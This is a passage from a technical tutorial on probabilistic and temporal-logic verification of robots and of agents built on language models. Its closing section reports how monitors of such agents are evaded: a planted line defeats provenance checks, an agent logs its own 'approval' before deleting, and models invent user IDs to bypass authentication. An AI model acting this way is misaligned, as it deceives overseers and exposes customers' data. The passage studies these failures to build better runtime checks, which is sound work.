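- From step 3 to step 50, an angle must reach at least 80 at some point between 5 and 20 steps later.
- Whenever the angle is at least 80 between steps 10 and 60, it must be below 60 throughout the period from 20 to 40 steps later.

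The two requirements conflict. Applied at step 5, the first requires the angle to reach 80 at some step s between 10 and 25. The second then requires it to stay below 60 from step s + 20 to step s + 40. But the first, applied at step s + 15, requires it to reach 80 between steps s + 20 and s + 35, so no system can satisfy both.

A tool can find such conflicts by testing whether anything could satisfy the combined formula. This problem, called satisfiability, is decidable for the STL formulas in the example because time moves in whole steps and every operator has a time limit.

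Probabilistic requirements can conflict in the same way. P≥0.95 [ F docked ] and P≥0.1 [ G ¬docked ] can't both hold, because the probabilities that the robot docks at some point and that it never docks must add up to 1, and here they would add up to at least 1.05. No tool can find every such conflict, because whether any Markov chain satisfies a given PCTL formula is undecidable.

Chodil and Kučera (2024), in *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every PCTL formula, whether some Markov chain with finitely many states satisfies it. A computer can look for a suitable chain with one state, then two, and so on, but if none exists, the search may never end.

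Some formulas hold only in infinite chains. Křetínský and Rotar (2018), in *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL*, discuss one that we can write for a robot as

P>0 [ G ( ¬docked ∧ P>0 [ F docked ] ) ]

The specification requires a positive probability that the robot never docks, even though it always has some chance of docking later. In a finite Markov chain, a robot that always has such a chance eventually docks with probability 1. But if its chance is 1/4 on the first attempt and halves after every miss, it has a 58% probability of never docking, even though every attempt could succeed. Modeling this takes infinitely many states, one for each number of misses.

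The problem is even harder if infinite chains count. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, proved that PCTL satisfiability then lies beyond the arithmetical hierarchy, even if "eventually" and "always" are the only temporal operators. The hierarchy ranks questions by how many alternations of "there is a number" and "for every number" it takes to state them in terms of something a computer can check. Asking whether a program stops takes one such phrase (there is a number of steps after which it stops), and asking whether it stops on every input takes two. No finite number is enough for PCTL satisfiability, so even an imaginary machine that could always tell whether an ordinary program stops would be unable to solve it.

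The proof translates a simple machine with two counters into a PCTL formula. Pairs of probabilities represent the counters' values, and the formula forces these pairs to change as the counters do. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine has a run that keeps returning to certain instructions forever. It follows that no system of proof rules can derive exactly the PCTL formulas that are true of every Markov chain. It also follows that no tool can always tell whether two PCTL formulas are equivalent, a check that the LTL tutor performs on its altered LTL formulas.

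Satisfiability remains decidable for several kinds of PCTL formula:

- formulas that only compare probabilities with 0 and 1, as in "with probability 1" or "with positive probability"
- formulas in which every temporal operator has a deadline
- some formulas without deadlines, such as those of the form "with probability 1, always …" that contain no "or" and in which every inner "always" also has probability 1

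For the last kind, Křetínský and Rotar show that every satisfiable formula has a model with no more states than the formula has symbols. The second kind is the most useful for robots because it covers requirements such as docking within seven attempts.

None of this affects checking a PCTL formula on a given finite Markov chain. The chain supplies all the probabilities, whereas satisfiability concerns every possible chain. But for belief programs, even checking a given program is undecidable in general.

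An engineer can often show that a set of requirements is consistent by finding one small model that satisfies them all. The docking robot's three-state model shows that "docks within seven attempts" and "never falls" can both have probability at least 0.95. Failing to find a small model is weaker evidence that the requirements are inconsistent, because a larger one might satisfy them.

### An order for the checks

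The checks differ in what they need and what they cost, so a team might apply them in this order:

1. **Collect examples before writing the formula.** The owner describes a few runs that should pass and a few that should fail. For a probability bound, the owner also needs an example with numbers, like the one with the two alarms.
2. **Compare the formula with its likely mistakes.** Someone other than the formula's author labels the traces that separate them. Reviewers should also look for a run that the formula allows and the owner would hate, since people who are asked only for approval tend to give it.
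3. **Check that the requirements are consistent.** If the formulas belong to a decidable kind, a tool can do this. Otherwise the team looks for a small model that satisfies all of them.
4. **Run the model checker and question the result.** After a failure, the owner looks at the counterexample and decides whether the program, the model or the formula is at fault. After a pass, the team checks for vacuity.
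5. **Check coverage.** This comes late because every change to the model requires another run of the checker, and because vacuous properties would make the results misleading.

The first three steps don't need a model of the robot, so they can begin while the robot is still being designed. Whenever someone changes a formula in a later step, the formula should go back to the second step, with the owner's original examples.

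## Where do the probabilities come from, and how much can they be trusted?

Checking the requirement "the robot docks with probability at least 0.95" also means knowing the probabilities that the robot docks (0.60), misses (0.37) or falls (0.03) on each attempt.

The 0.95 is a chosen threshold. It can be too low or too high for the job, but no measurement can show that it is false. The other three numbers describe wheels, sensors and a platform, and they can be wrong.

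### Choosing a threshold

Some thresholds come from a target for how much harm people will accept. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to define the criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven manual vehicles, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for cars that park themselves but did not change the footnote.

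According to guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, the figure comes from aggregated data on current road accidents in the EU. The guidance acknowledges that these data leave out how well careful drivers perform. The totals include accidents involving drunk and tired drivers, so a car that only matched the average would probably drive less safely than a careful person.

In its comments on the draft regulation, the European Transport Safety Council asked for stricter criteria that use recent data for the same service and area and require more safety than people achieve there now. For example, it said that old national figures for all kinds of vehicle could allow an automated parking system that is less safe than today's drivers in car parks.

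Thresholds can also come from a comparison with people. UN News (2026) reports that new UN rules require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. This yields a number only after someone has measured human drivers in the same conditions. According to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the draft rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. A team that wants to verify a formula would still have to supply its own threshold.

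The third source is the trade-off between speed and falls. Suppose a fast docking attempt takes one minute and a careful one takes two. With the careful program, the robot needs 2.3 more minutes per run on average, but it falls in 2.0% of runs instead of 4.8%. The careful program is worth using if a fall loses more than about 83 minutes of the robot's time. If a fall would break the robot, the owner could reasonably set the threshold at 0.97, which only the careful program meets.

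*Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) automates part of this reasoning for a home robot. The robot serves a person with memory loss who wanders unpredictably through the same rooms. Ideally it would move slowly and serve the person quickly, but it can't always do both. The researchers combined six speed limits with ten time limits, ordered the 60 combinations from strictest to loosest, and used PRISM to compute the probability of success for each. The useful combinations are the strictest ones that still reach the chosen probability. The method doesn't choose that probability, but it shows the owner how far the speed or time limit would have to be loosened for each choice.

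### Per hour, per run or per kilometre

If a robot has a 0.999 probability of getting through each hour without an accident, and the hours are independent, its probability of getting through 1,000 hours (about six weeks of continuous work) without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To reach 0.999 over the whole 1,000 hours, it would need about 0.999999 per hour.

Fleet size matters in the same way. At 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, 1,500 cars that each drive 3,000 hours a year would cause 0.45 deaths a year on average, and a million such cars would cause 300.

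Changing the unit can also change how strict a limit is. The 2026 rules let a parking system drive at up to 30 km/h. At that speed, a limit of one death per ten million hours equals one per 300 million kilometres. At 100 km/h, it equals one per billion kilometres. The same hourly limit therefore allows the slower car more than three times as many deaths per kilometre.

The EU figure is an expected number of deaths rather than a probability, because one crash can kill several people. If one step of the model lasts a second and each death has a reward of 1, the formula is R≤10⁻⁷ [ C≤3600 ], where R, the operator for expected totals, replaces P.

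### Estimating the model's probabilities

Most transition probabilities come from counting. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Parker, 2019) describes mobile robots with a navigation model whose probabilities came from logs of the robots' earlier runs. For an underwater vehicle, the inputs were models of battery use, equipment failures and tides. The paper lists how to represent errors in the model as an open challenge.

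Suppose engineers watch the docking robot make 1,000 attempts and count 600 dockings, 370 misses and 30 falls. The best estimate of the fall probability is 0.03, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.020 to 0.043. Let us round this to 0.02 to 0.04 and hold the probability of success at 0.60. The probability of eventually docking is 0.60 / (0.60 + f), where f is the fall probability:

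| Fall probability per attempt | Probability of eventually docking | At least 0.95? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.968 | yes |
| 0.03 | 0.952 | yes |
| 0.04 | 0.9375 | no |

The answer changes at a fall probability of about 0.0316, which is well inside the interval, so the verdict should be "undetermined". The "yes" is correct if the fall probability is exactly 0.03, but 1,000 attempts can't establish that value.

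More data would eventually show whether the robot meets the threshold. If the true probability of a fall is 0.03, narrowing the interval enough to exclude 0.0316 takes roughly 45,000 attempts, including about 1,350 falls. Adding a lip to the platform would be easier. The owner could also accept a threshold of 0.93, which the robot meets for every value in the interval.

### Models with intervals

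An interval MDP gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability instead of a single value. The probabilities can take any values within their intervals, as long as those for all outcomes of an action add up to 1. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) recommends such models when exact probabilities are hard to obtain but data can supply bounds.

The checker looks for the worst allowed set, as if a hostile "nature" picked it. Suppose all three of the docking robot's probabilities are uncertain:

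| Outcome | Lowest | Highest | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docks | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Misses | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Falls | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

To find the worst case, we first give every outcome its lowest probability. These add up to 0.93, which leaves 0.07 to distribute. Falling is the worst outcome, so we add as much to it as its interval allows, which is 0.02, and add the remaining 0.05 to missing. The robot then docks eventually with probability 0.57/0.61 ≈ 0.934, compared with 0.63/0.65 ≈ 0.969 in the best case.

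With several states and actions, the same step becomes part of an equation for each state s that hasn't reached the target:

x(s) = max over actions a of [ min over allowed probabilities p of Σ p(s′) · x(s′) ]

The robot picks the action, nature picks the probabilities, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. Intervals don't make checking much harder in principle. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a proof that PCTL can be checked on interval MDPs in polynomial time.

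The difficulty is getting intervals narrow enough to be useful. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the usual way to build them. For each action in each state, the engineer counts the outcomes and computes a confidence interval for the probability of each one. An action that nobody has tried gets the interval from 0 to 1. All the intervals must be right at once, so they have to share the permitted error. If a model has 10,000 unknown probabilities and an overall error of one in a thousand, each interval can have only a one in ten million chance of being wrong, which makes it about 1.6 times as wide as it would be if it were allowed the whole error.

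This can leave almost no information about the property. In one of Schnitzer and colleagues' test models, a Mars rover collects samples while receiving commands over unreliable satellite channels. After 100,000 simulated missions, the ordinary intervals showed only that the best policy succeeds with probability between 0 and 0.797.

Their remedy uses what engineers already know about the system. The chance that a command gets through depends in a known way on the rover's position and on a few channel reliabilities that are the same everywhere. Every observation therefore helps to estimate those reliabilities. This method gave a range from 0.488 to 0.515 on the same data, and the computation took 115 seconds instead of 92.

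The narrower range depends on the assumed structure being right, and the method can sometimes detect that it isn't. Suppose an engineer assumes that a wet floor exactly doubles the docking robot's chance of falling. The data give a range of 0.02 to 0.04 for a dry floor and 0.10 to 0.14 for a wet one. Doubling the dry range gives at most 0.08, so no value fits both, and either the assumption is wrong or the sample was very unusual. Considering the two intervals separately would not have revealed this conflict. Even if a value did fit both, the assumed structure could still be wrong.

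### When an interval includes zero

A robot docking on a level floor can't fall, so it tries again after every miss. If its chance of success on each attempt is between 0.001 and 0.60, it eventually docks with probability 1, even in the worst case. If the interval starts at 0 instead, the chance could be 0 on every attempt, so the worst-case probability of ever docking is 0.

The standard equations can still handle "eventually" in such models, but properties such as "always eventually docked" need more care. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls a model stable if every possible transition has a minimum probability above zero, and proves that the usual methods for MDPs carry over to stable models. In an unstable model, nature can remove transitions by setting their probabilities to zero, so the check becomes a game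 between the robot and nature, which is harder to solve.

Bahmani and colleagues tested their two algorithms on models of a drone and a space shuttle with up to 14.9 million transitions, and both could handle them. All these models were stable, but models built from real data won't always be. For example, a 2025 method by Nazeri and colleagues for systems with unknown dynamics can produce intervals that include zero.

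Many tools avoid the problem by assuming that the engineer knows which transitions are possible. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that a tool can then replace a lower bound of zero on a transition's probability with a tiny positive number. For the robot on the level floor, that replacement alone changes the answer from 0 to 1, so anyone who makes the replacement should record it as an assumption.

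### How many trials without a failure?

A team may prefer to test the finished system and skip the transition probabilities. Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out p and everything above it with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

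For small p, this is about 3/p. The last column gives the number of trials needed if one of them fails:

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 10⁻⁷ | about 30 million | about 47 million |

If each trial is an hour of driving, the last row corresponds to the EU's indicative figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 34 years to complete 30 million hours. Most software would change many times in that period, and a new version may behave differently, so the hours driven with earlier versions would be weaker evidence about it.

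A car that is safer than required could still fail such a test. A car with half the permitted rate of fatal crashes would have only a 22% chance of driving 30 million hours without one, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate would have a 74% chance. Testing alone can't establish very small probabilities in any reasonable time, so the team also needs other evidence.

### Simulation and splitting the risk

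Statistical model checking simulates trials, which makes it practical to run millions of them. The formula for failure-free trials still applies, but its result describes the model rather than the real system. If the docking robot's real fall probability is 0.04, its chance of eventually docking is 0.9375, and more runs of a model that uses 0.03 would only give a more precise estimate of 0.952.

A simulator also has to pick one value from each interval, and in a large model it may be hard to tell which values are worst.

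The JRC guidance accepts simulation as evidence for automated vehicles. One of its methods tests many traffic situations and weights each by how often it occurs. The result is valid only if the situations, their weights and the simulated sensor weaknesses are realistic. According to the guidance, data on the most severe crashes are scarce.

Another of its methods splits a rare failure into several less rare ones. Suppose a car hits an obstacle only if its camera and its radar both miss it, and the limit is one collision in a million encounters. Showing this directly with 95% confidence takes about three million encounters without a collision. If the two sensors fail independently, it is enough to show that each misses at most one obstacle in a thousand. That takes 3,688 encounters per sensor without a miss, because each sensor's limit must be shown with 97.5% confidence to give 95% for the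 combined claim.

The argument holds only if the sensors fail independently. If heavy rain blinds both sensors in one encounter in 10,000, each can still meet its own limit, but the car misses obstacles 100 times as often as allowed. The guidance therefore asks manufacturers to use the system's design to justify assuming independence. Testing the sensors one at a time can't show that they fail independently.

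### Stating and monitoring the environment assumptions

An average probability can hide important differences between conditions. The docking robot's fall probability of 0.03 might come from a floor that is dry in 90% of attempts, with a fall probability of 0.02, and wet in the other 10%, with a fall probability of 0.12. If the floor stays the same throughout a run and the success probability remains 0.60 on both floors, the robot eventually docks with probability 0.968 on a dry floor and 0.833 on a wet one, so it meets the 0.95 threshold only when the floor is dry.

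"The floor is dry" is then an environment assumption. The designer could, for example, have the robot check a moisture sensor and refuse to dock on a wet floor, or write the specification to allow wet floors but limit how common they are. If the floor is wet in 10% of runs, the overall probability is 0.954, which is enough. If it is wet in 30%, the probability falls to 0.927.

The EU rules handle assumptions in a similar way. The manufacturer must describe the conditions in which the vehicle can operate, such as road types and the absence of snow. Under the 2026 amendment, a parking system must check these conditions before it switches on. The 2022 regulation (on EUR-Lex) also requires manufacturers who depart from its standard test values to document their assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service.

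Checking an assumed probability requires counting outcomes over many runs. Suppose the verification assumed a fall probability of at most 0.04, and the operator counts nine falls in the next 100 attempts. If the assumption were true, the chance of nine or more falls would be under 2%, so the operator should stop and investigate. An operator who repeats this test every day will get some false alarms, and requiring a higher count to trigger the alarm would reduce them.

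### Predictions compared with real robots

Few projects check whether verified probabilities match what robots do. *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, by Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, does so for missions in partly unknown surroundings. Their tool combines the robot's actual mission program with models of the robot, its sensors and the building. The researchers measured each robot's motion errors beforehand to set the probabilities.

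The designer marks where obstacles may be, and the tool represents the position of each possible obstacle, and of the robot, as a probability distribution. As the simulated mission advances, part of the robot's distribution meets an obstacle and has to swerve while the rest continues straight. The tool tags these parts so that it applies the swerve only to the part that met the obstacle.

In the first mission, two robots took turns advancing through a building towards a biohazard. The researchers ran it 100 times with one to three rubbish bins in varying positions, and compared the results with the predictions only after both were complete. At the edge of the range where the tool predicted success with probability 1, the measured rate was 0.9901. The two agree well, but with one failure in 100 trials, the true failure probability could still be as high as about 0.047, at 95% confidence.

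The tests also met the model's assumptions, with the bins always inside the marked areas. The model assumed that messages between the robots arrived instantly and without errors, so its prediction doesn't apply to a building with poor wireless reception.

The largest error that Lyons and colleagues report comes from a later mission in which one robot navigated with a laser scanner and a map. For a time limit of 415 seconds, the tool predicted success with probability 0.18, but the robot succeeded in 76% of its 50 trials. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The limit was in the range where the probability of finishing rises steeply from 0 to 1, so a small error in the predicted travel time could produce a large error in the probability. The researchers advise mission designers to avoid limits in that range. An owner who needs the robot back within 415 seconds would have to make it faster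 or improve the model.

Small errors in position can matter just as much. For another mission, the tool predicted that a robot without the laser and map would collide with something on every run. When the researchers moved the last few waypoints by 15 centimetres, it predicted success. They didn't run this version on a real robot, but a similar error in a map could evidently reverse a prediction.

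## What changes when the agent is built on a language model?

Suppose an online shop handles its returns with an agent built on a language model. The model reads the customer's message and the shop's policy, then writes either a reply or a tool call, which is a request to run a function such as `get_order_details` with particular arguments. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a final reply.

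The agent is still a policy in the MDP sense, because it chooses each step based on what has happened so far. But a verifier can learn much less from reading it. The coffee robot's program was three lines long, so Liu and Lakemeyer could list every test in it. The shop agent has billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them when it will skip an identity check.

The transition probabilities are missing too. Engineers could count the docking robot's falls because every attempt started from the same state. A language model's next output can depend on the entire conversation, and almost no conversation happens twice. Any counts go out of date when the provider replaces the model, and they don't cover an attacker who plants instructions in an email the agent will read.

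No one can list the possible actions either. The shop may offer only a dozen tools, but their arguments can be any text, and some agents have a tool that runs whatever code the model writes.

An engineer can still observe the trace of messages, tool calls and results, and state properties of it. Dantas and colleagues treat an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and use LTLf, a version of LTL for traces that end. Some formulas have a different meaning in LTLf. For example, "always eventually logged out" means only that the agent is logged out at the last step.

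### From a policy sentence to a formula

The benchmark τ-bench simulates customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. A first attempt at a formula might be

¬read W lookup

where "read" means that the agent calls `get_order_details` and "lookup" means that it calls `find_user_id_by_email`. The weak until, W, is right here because a customer who only asks about opening hours never needs to be looked up.

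This formula ignores whose order the agent reads and whether the lookup succeeded. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give a version that refers to the data. In simplified notation, it is

∀t ( read(o) at t → ∃t′ < t ( lookup at t′ ∧ result(t′) ≠ "not found" ∧ owner(o) = result(t′) ) )

In words, before every reading of an order o, there must have been a successful lookup that returned the order's owner. Their formula also requires the order to exist. Some example runs show the difference:

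| Run | First attempt | Version with data | Shop's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email lookup finds Sofia, agent reads Sofia's order | accepted | accepted | allowed |
| Agent reads Sofia's order, then looks her up | rejected | rejected | forbidden |
| Email lookup fails, agent reads Sofia's order | accepted | rejected | forbidden |
| Email lookup finds Mia, agent reads Sofia's order | accepted | rejected | forbidden |
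| Lookup by name and zip code finds Sofia, agent reads her order | rejected | rejected | allowed |

The last row shows that the formula doesn't fully match the sentence, because the formula mentions only the email lookup. Adding the other lookup as an alternative would fix this. The formula also covers only one tool. Since the policy applies to "any task", every other tool that touches customer data needs a similar formula.

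We could put the formula inside a P operator and require it to hold with probability at least 0.999, but we have no model from which to compute that probability. Estimating it takes about 3,000 conversations without a violation, and the result would apply only to similar customers. Alternatively, we can check each tool call before it runs and refuse any that would break the formula. We then need no probability, provided the checker can determine which propositions are true.

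### Where the atomic propositions come from

Software can check some propositions exactly. The trace records the tool's name, arguments and result, and a short function can look up who owns an order in the shop's database.

Even an exact proposition may mean less than its name suggests. In the formula above, "authenticated" means that an email lookup returned an ID, so anyone who knows Sofia's email address can pass. The model might also supply an identifier the customer never gave. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that models often got past authentication by inventing user IDs.

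One remedy is to require that a value come from a trusted source earlier in the trace. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on recorded attacks. An attacker could defeat the simple version by planting one line in the data the agent reads, which hid 94% to 99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the particular lookup that produced it prevented this evasion without reducing detection or raising more false alarms.

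Other propositions have to be guessed from tool names. Kekatos and colleagues wrote general formulas such as "every destructive action needs an earlier approval", and used keywords to decide which tools count as destructive and which as approvals. The keyword "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. After correcting this and a similar error, they detected 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%.

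In one recorded attack, the agent called `confirm_for_deletion` and then `delete`. The monitor raised no alarm because it treated the first call as approval. But the agent had made that call itself, and the call alone doesn't show that any person agreed to the deletion.

The recordings also limited the test, because nobody ever approved anything in those from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions. The rule "every risky action needs an approval" therefore banned all risky actions, and the monitor also raised alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs. For banking tasks, where moving money is routine, the monitor flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

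A proposition such as "the message is harmful" depends on the meaning of free text, so evaluating it requires a classifier, often another language model. Suppose the property is that the agent never sends a harmful message, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful messages but also flags 1% of harmless ones. If 10 of the agent's next 1,000 messages would be harmful, and the classifier's errors are independent, it catches all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. It also blocks about ten harmless messages. The checker guarantees only that no flagged message is sent, which differs from the property the owner wanted. An attacker who can try many wordings will get harmful messages past the classifier more often than these average rates imply.

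### Blocking calls that would break a formula

Kamath and colleagues built a system called Agent-C that enforces formulas like the one for reading orders. Its language has five basic forms:

- *Before*: every call of one tool needs an earlier call of another.
- *After*: every call of one tool needs a later call of another, as when an opened file must be closed.
- *Seq*: two calls must both occur, in a given order.
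- *Forall*: every call of a tool must meet a condition on its arguments.
- *Exists*: at least one call must meet such a condition.

Conditions can refer to the arguments of calls, the results of earlier calls, and the current state of the database. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the specification. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With models whose weights are public, it can discard part of a call and keep the rest.

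Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows leaves the specification satisfiable, and that every run that ends normally satisfies it. The condition that the run ends normally matters for *After*. While the agent is running, it can always close the file later, so no call breaks the rule. If the model stops without closing it, Agent-C can only record that the run ended in an error. The proof also assumes that no other process changes the database between the check and the call.

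They tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy throughout:

| Model and tasks | Followed the policy, alone | Followed the policy, with Agent-C | Completed, alone | Completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
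| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% is expected, given the proof. It is more informative that blocking calls didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, and doubled it for the weakest model in the table. In 17 further shop tasks, a simulated customer tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may need less help.

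Some of the policy depends on the customer's agreement, which Agent-C can't observe directly. Kamath and colleagues added a tool, `action_confirmed`, whose only effect is to record that the customer said yes. The model apparently calls this tool itself, so if it misreads the customer's reply, it could satisfy the formula without the customer's permission.

### Rules that check one action at a time

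An engineer may prefer short rules to temporal formulas. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give this example for an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent makes a transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, requests the user's approval. Other rules can stop the agent, run a fixed action instead, or prompt the model to reconsider.

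The condition in an AgentSpec rule is a Python function that receives the user's instruction and the trace so far. The function can look at past events, but AgentSpec has no "before" or "until" operators, so the rule's author has to program the temporal part by hand. AgentSpec guarantees only that the rule applies when the function returns "true". One such function decides whether a household robot may pour water onto an object by checking a list of objects that may get wet, so mistakes in the list lead to mistakes in applying the rule.

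With handwritten rules, AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. In a simulated household, it stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model and tested on unseen cases caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards, which is probably a better guide to how well AgentSpec would handle unfamiliar risks.

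### Learning a Markov chain from logs

Neither Agent-C nor AgentSpec estimates how likely a violation is. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability by recording an agent's runs and fitting a Markov chain to them. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, here "stove on", "robot in kitchen" and "away too long". Each combination that can occur is one state of the chain.
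2. Software counts the transitions in the logs. In 31 of the 184 transitions recorded from the state with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, the stove was on at the next step, so the estimate is about 0.17. The software also adds 1 to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that a rare event missing from the logs doesn't get probability zero.
3. As the robot works, PRISM computes P=? [ G ¬unsafe ] from the current state. If the result falls below a threshold, ProbGuard warns the model or stops the run.

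The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. With a threshold of 0.9, the results were:

| Response to a low probability | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the model | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the run | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Stopping made the agent much safer, mostly by preventing it from doing its job.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a simulated car whose software doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 0.7, it warned of violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but raised a false alarm in every safe run. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned up to 15.8 seconds ahead.

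The estimates depend on the Markov assumption, which is a strong one for a language model. Suppose the robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on, either to fetch a parcel or because the model is treating dinner as finished. It stays away too long in 1% of the parcel cases and 40% of the dinner cases. The chain puts both in the same state, so it gives them the same estimated risk. If nine in ten absences are for parcels, that estimate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 4.9%. A monitor that warns when the probability of safety falls below 0.9 would therefore give no warning, even when the real risk is 40%. Adding the reason for leaving to the state would help, but only if it could be inferred reliably from the trace.

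ProbGuard's method can come with a statistical guarantee, but the tested chains, each learned from 30 runs, didn't have one. For the household tasks, the general guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs to get the computed probability within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. It covers errors from too little data but not errors from a poor choice of states. The logs also come from uninterrupted runs, so the chain doesn't describe what the model does after a warning.

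Dantas and colleagues class only one of the 38 studies in their survey, ProbGuard, as probabilistic, while 13 rest on temporal logic. The true number of probabilistic studies is probably a little higher. When they repeated their search as a check, they found ten eligible studies that the survey had missed. One describes ShieldAgent, which, according to the ProbGuard researchers, uses probability to weigh the relevance of its rules.

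### Probabilistic contracts for three stages

In a May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose a way to combine several such checks. They argue that no check at a single stage can cover all of an agent's safety, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms before 15:00 and bring water if needed.

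| Layer | What it can use | What it checks in the example |
|---|---|---|
| User | The instructions and the rules | The plan doesn't enter rooms during rest hours |
| Operational | Sensor readings before the robot acts | Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the robot skips it |
| Functional | Positions and speeds during movement | The robot stays under the speed limit in a dim corridor |

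Each layer has a contract, which consists of an assumption, a guarantee and the probability that the guarantee holds when the assumption does. The user layer's guarantee is the operational layer's assumption, and so on down. If U, O and F stand for the three guarantees, the probability that all of them hold is

P(U ∧ O ∧ F) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

With values of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.995, the product is about 0.965. If the engineers know only the separate probabilities P(U), P(O) and P(F), they can still get a lower bound by subtracting the sum of the failure probabilities from 1. Three layers at 0.9 give a bound of 0.7, but three at 0.6 give no useful bound. These figures are for one plan, and the risk grows with the number of plans.

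The arithmetic is sound, but nobody yet knows how to reliably estimate the probabilities it needs. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem because an agent's successive actions aren't independent samples. They also leave open how the contracts should weaken when conditions drift from those in which engineers measured the probabilities, and how to extend the contracts to several agents.

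Their claim that three layers are the minimum is harder to assess. A single monitor running from the first instruction to the last movement would eventually have access to all the information. They reply that such a monitor would contain the three stages, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a layer. In practice, approving a plan before the robot has looked at the corridor can't show that the corridor is clear.

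### Why safe actions don't add up to a safe task

A rule about single actions has the form G allowed, which means every action the agent takes is allowed. An agent that refuses every request satisfies this rule. The shop's owner wants F done ∧ G allowed, which means the agent finishes the task and breaks no rule on the way. Dantas and colleagues use "safe success rate" for the share of tasks where both conditions hold.

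Allowed actions can also combine into something forbidden. If the rule limits each transfer to $100, ten transfers can still move $1,000, and only a formula that limits the total over the whole run can rule that out. Small risks also accumulate. If each action is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all 50 actions in a task are safe with probability of about 0.61.

What the agent does after a block matters just as much, because blocking a shortcut doesn't make the agent able to do the task properly. Suppose an agent without checks completes 40 of 100 tasks, 35 of them by skipping authentication. A perfect check stops all 35 shortcuts, leaving 5 safe completions. If the agent then finds a proper way to finish a fifth of the blocked tasks, the total rises to 12.

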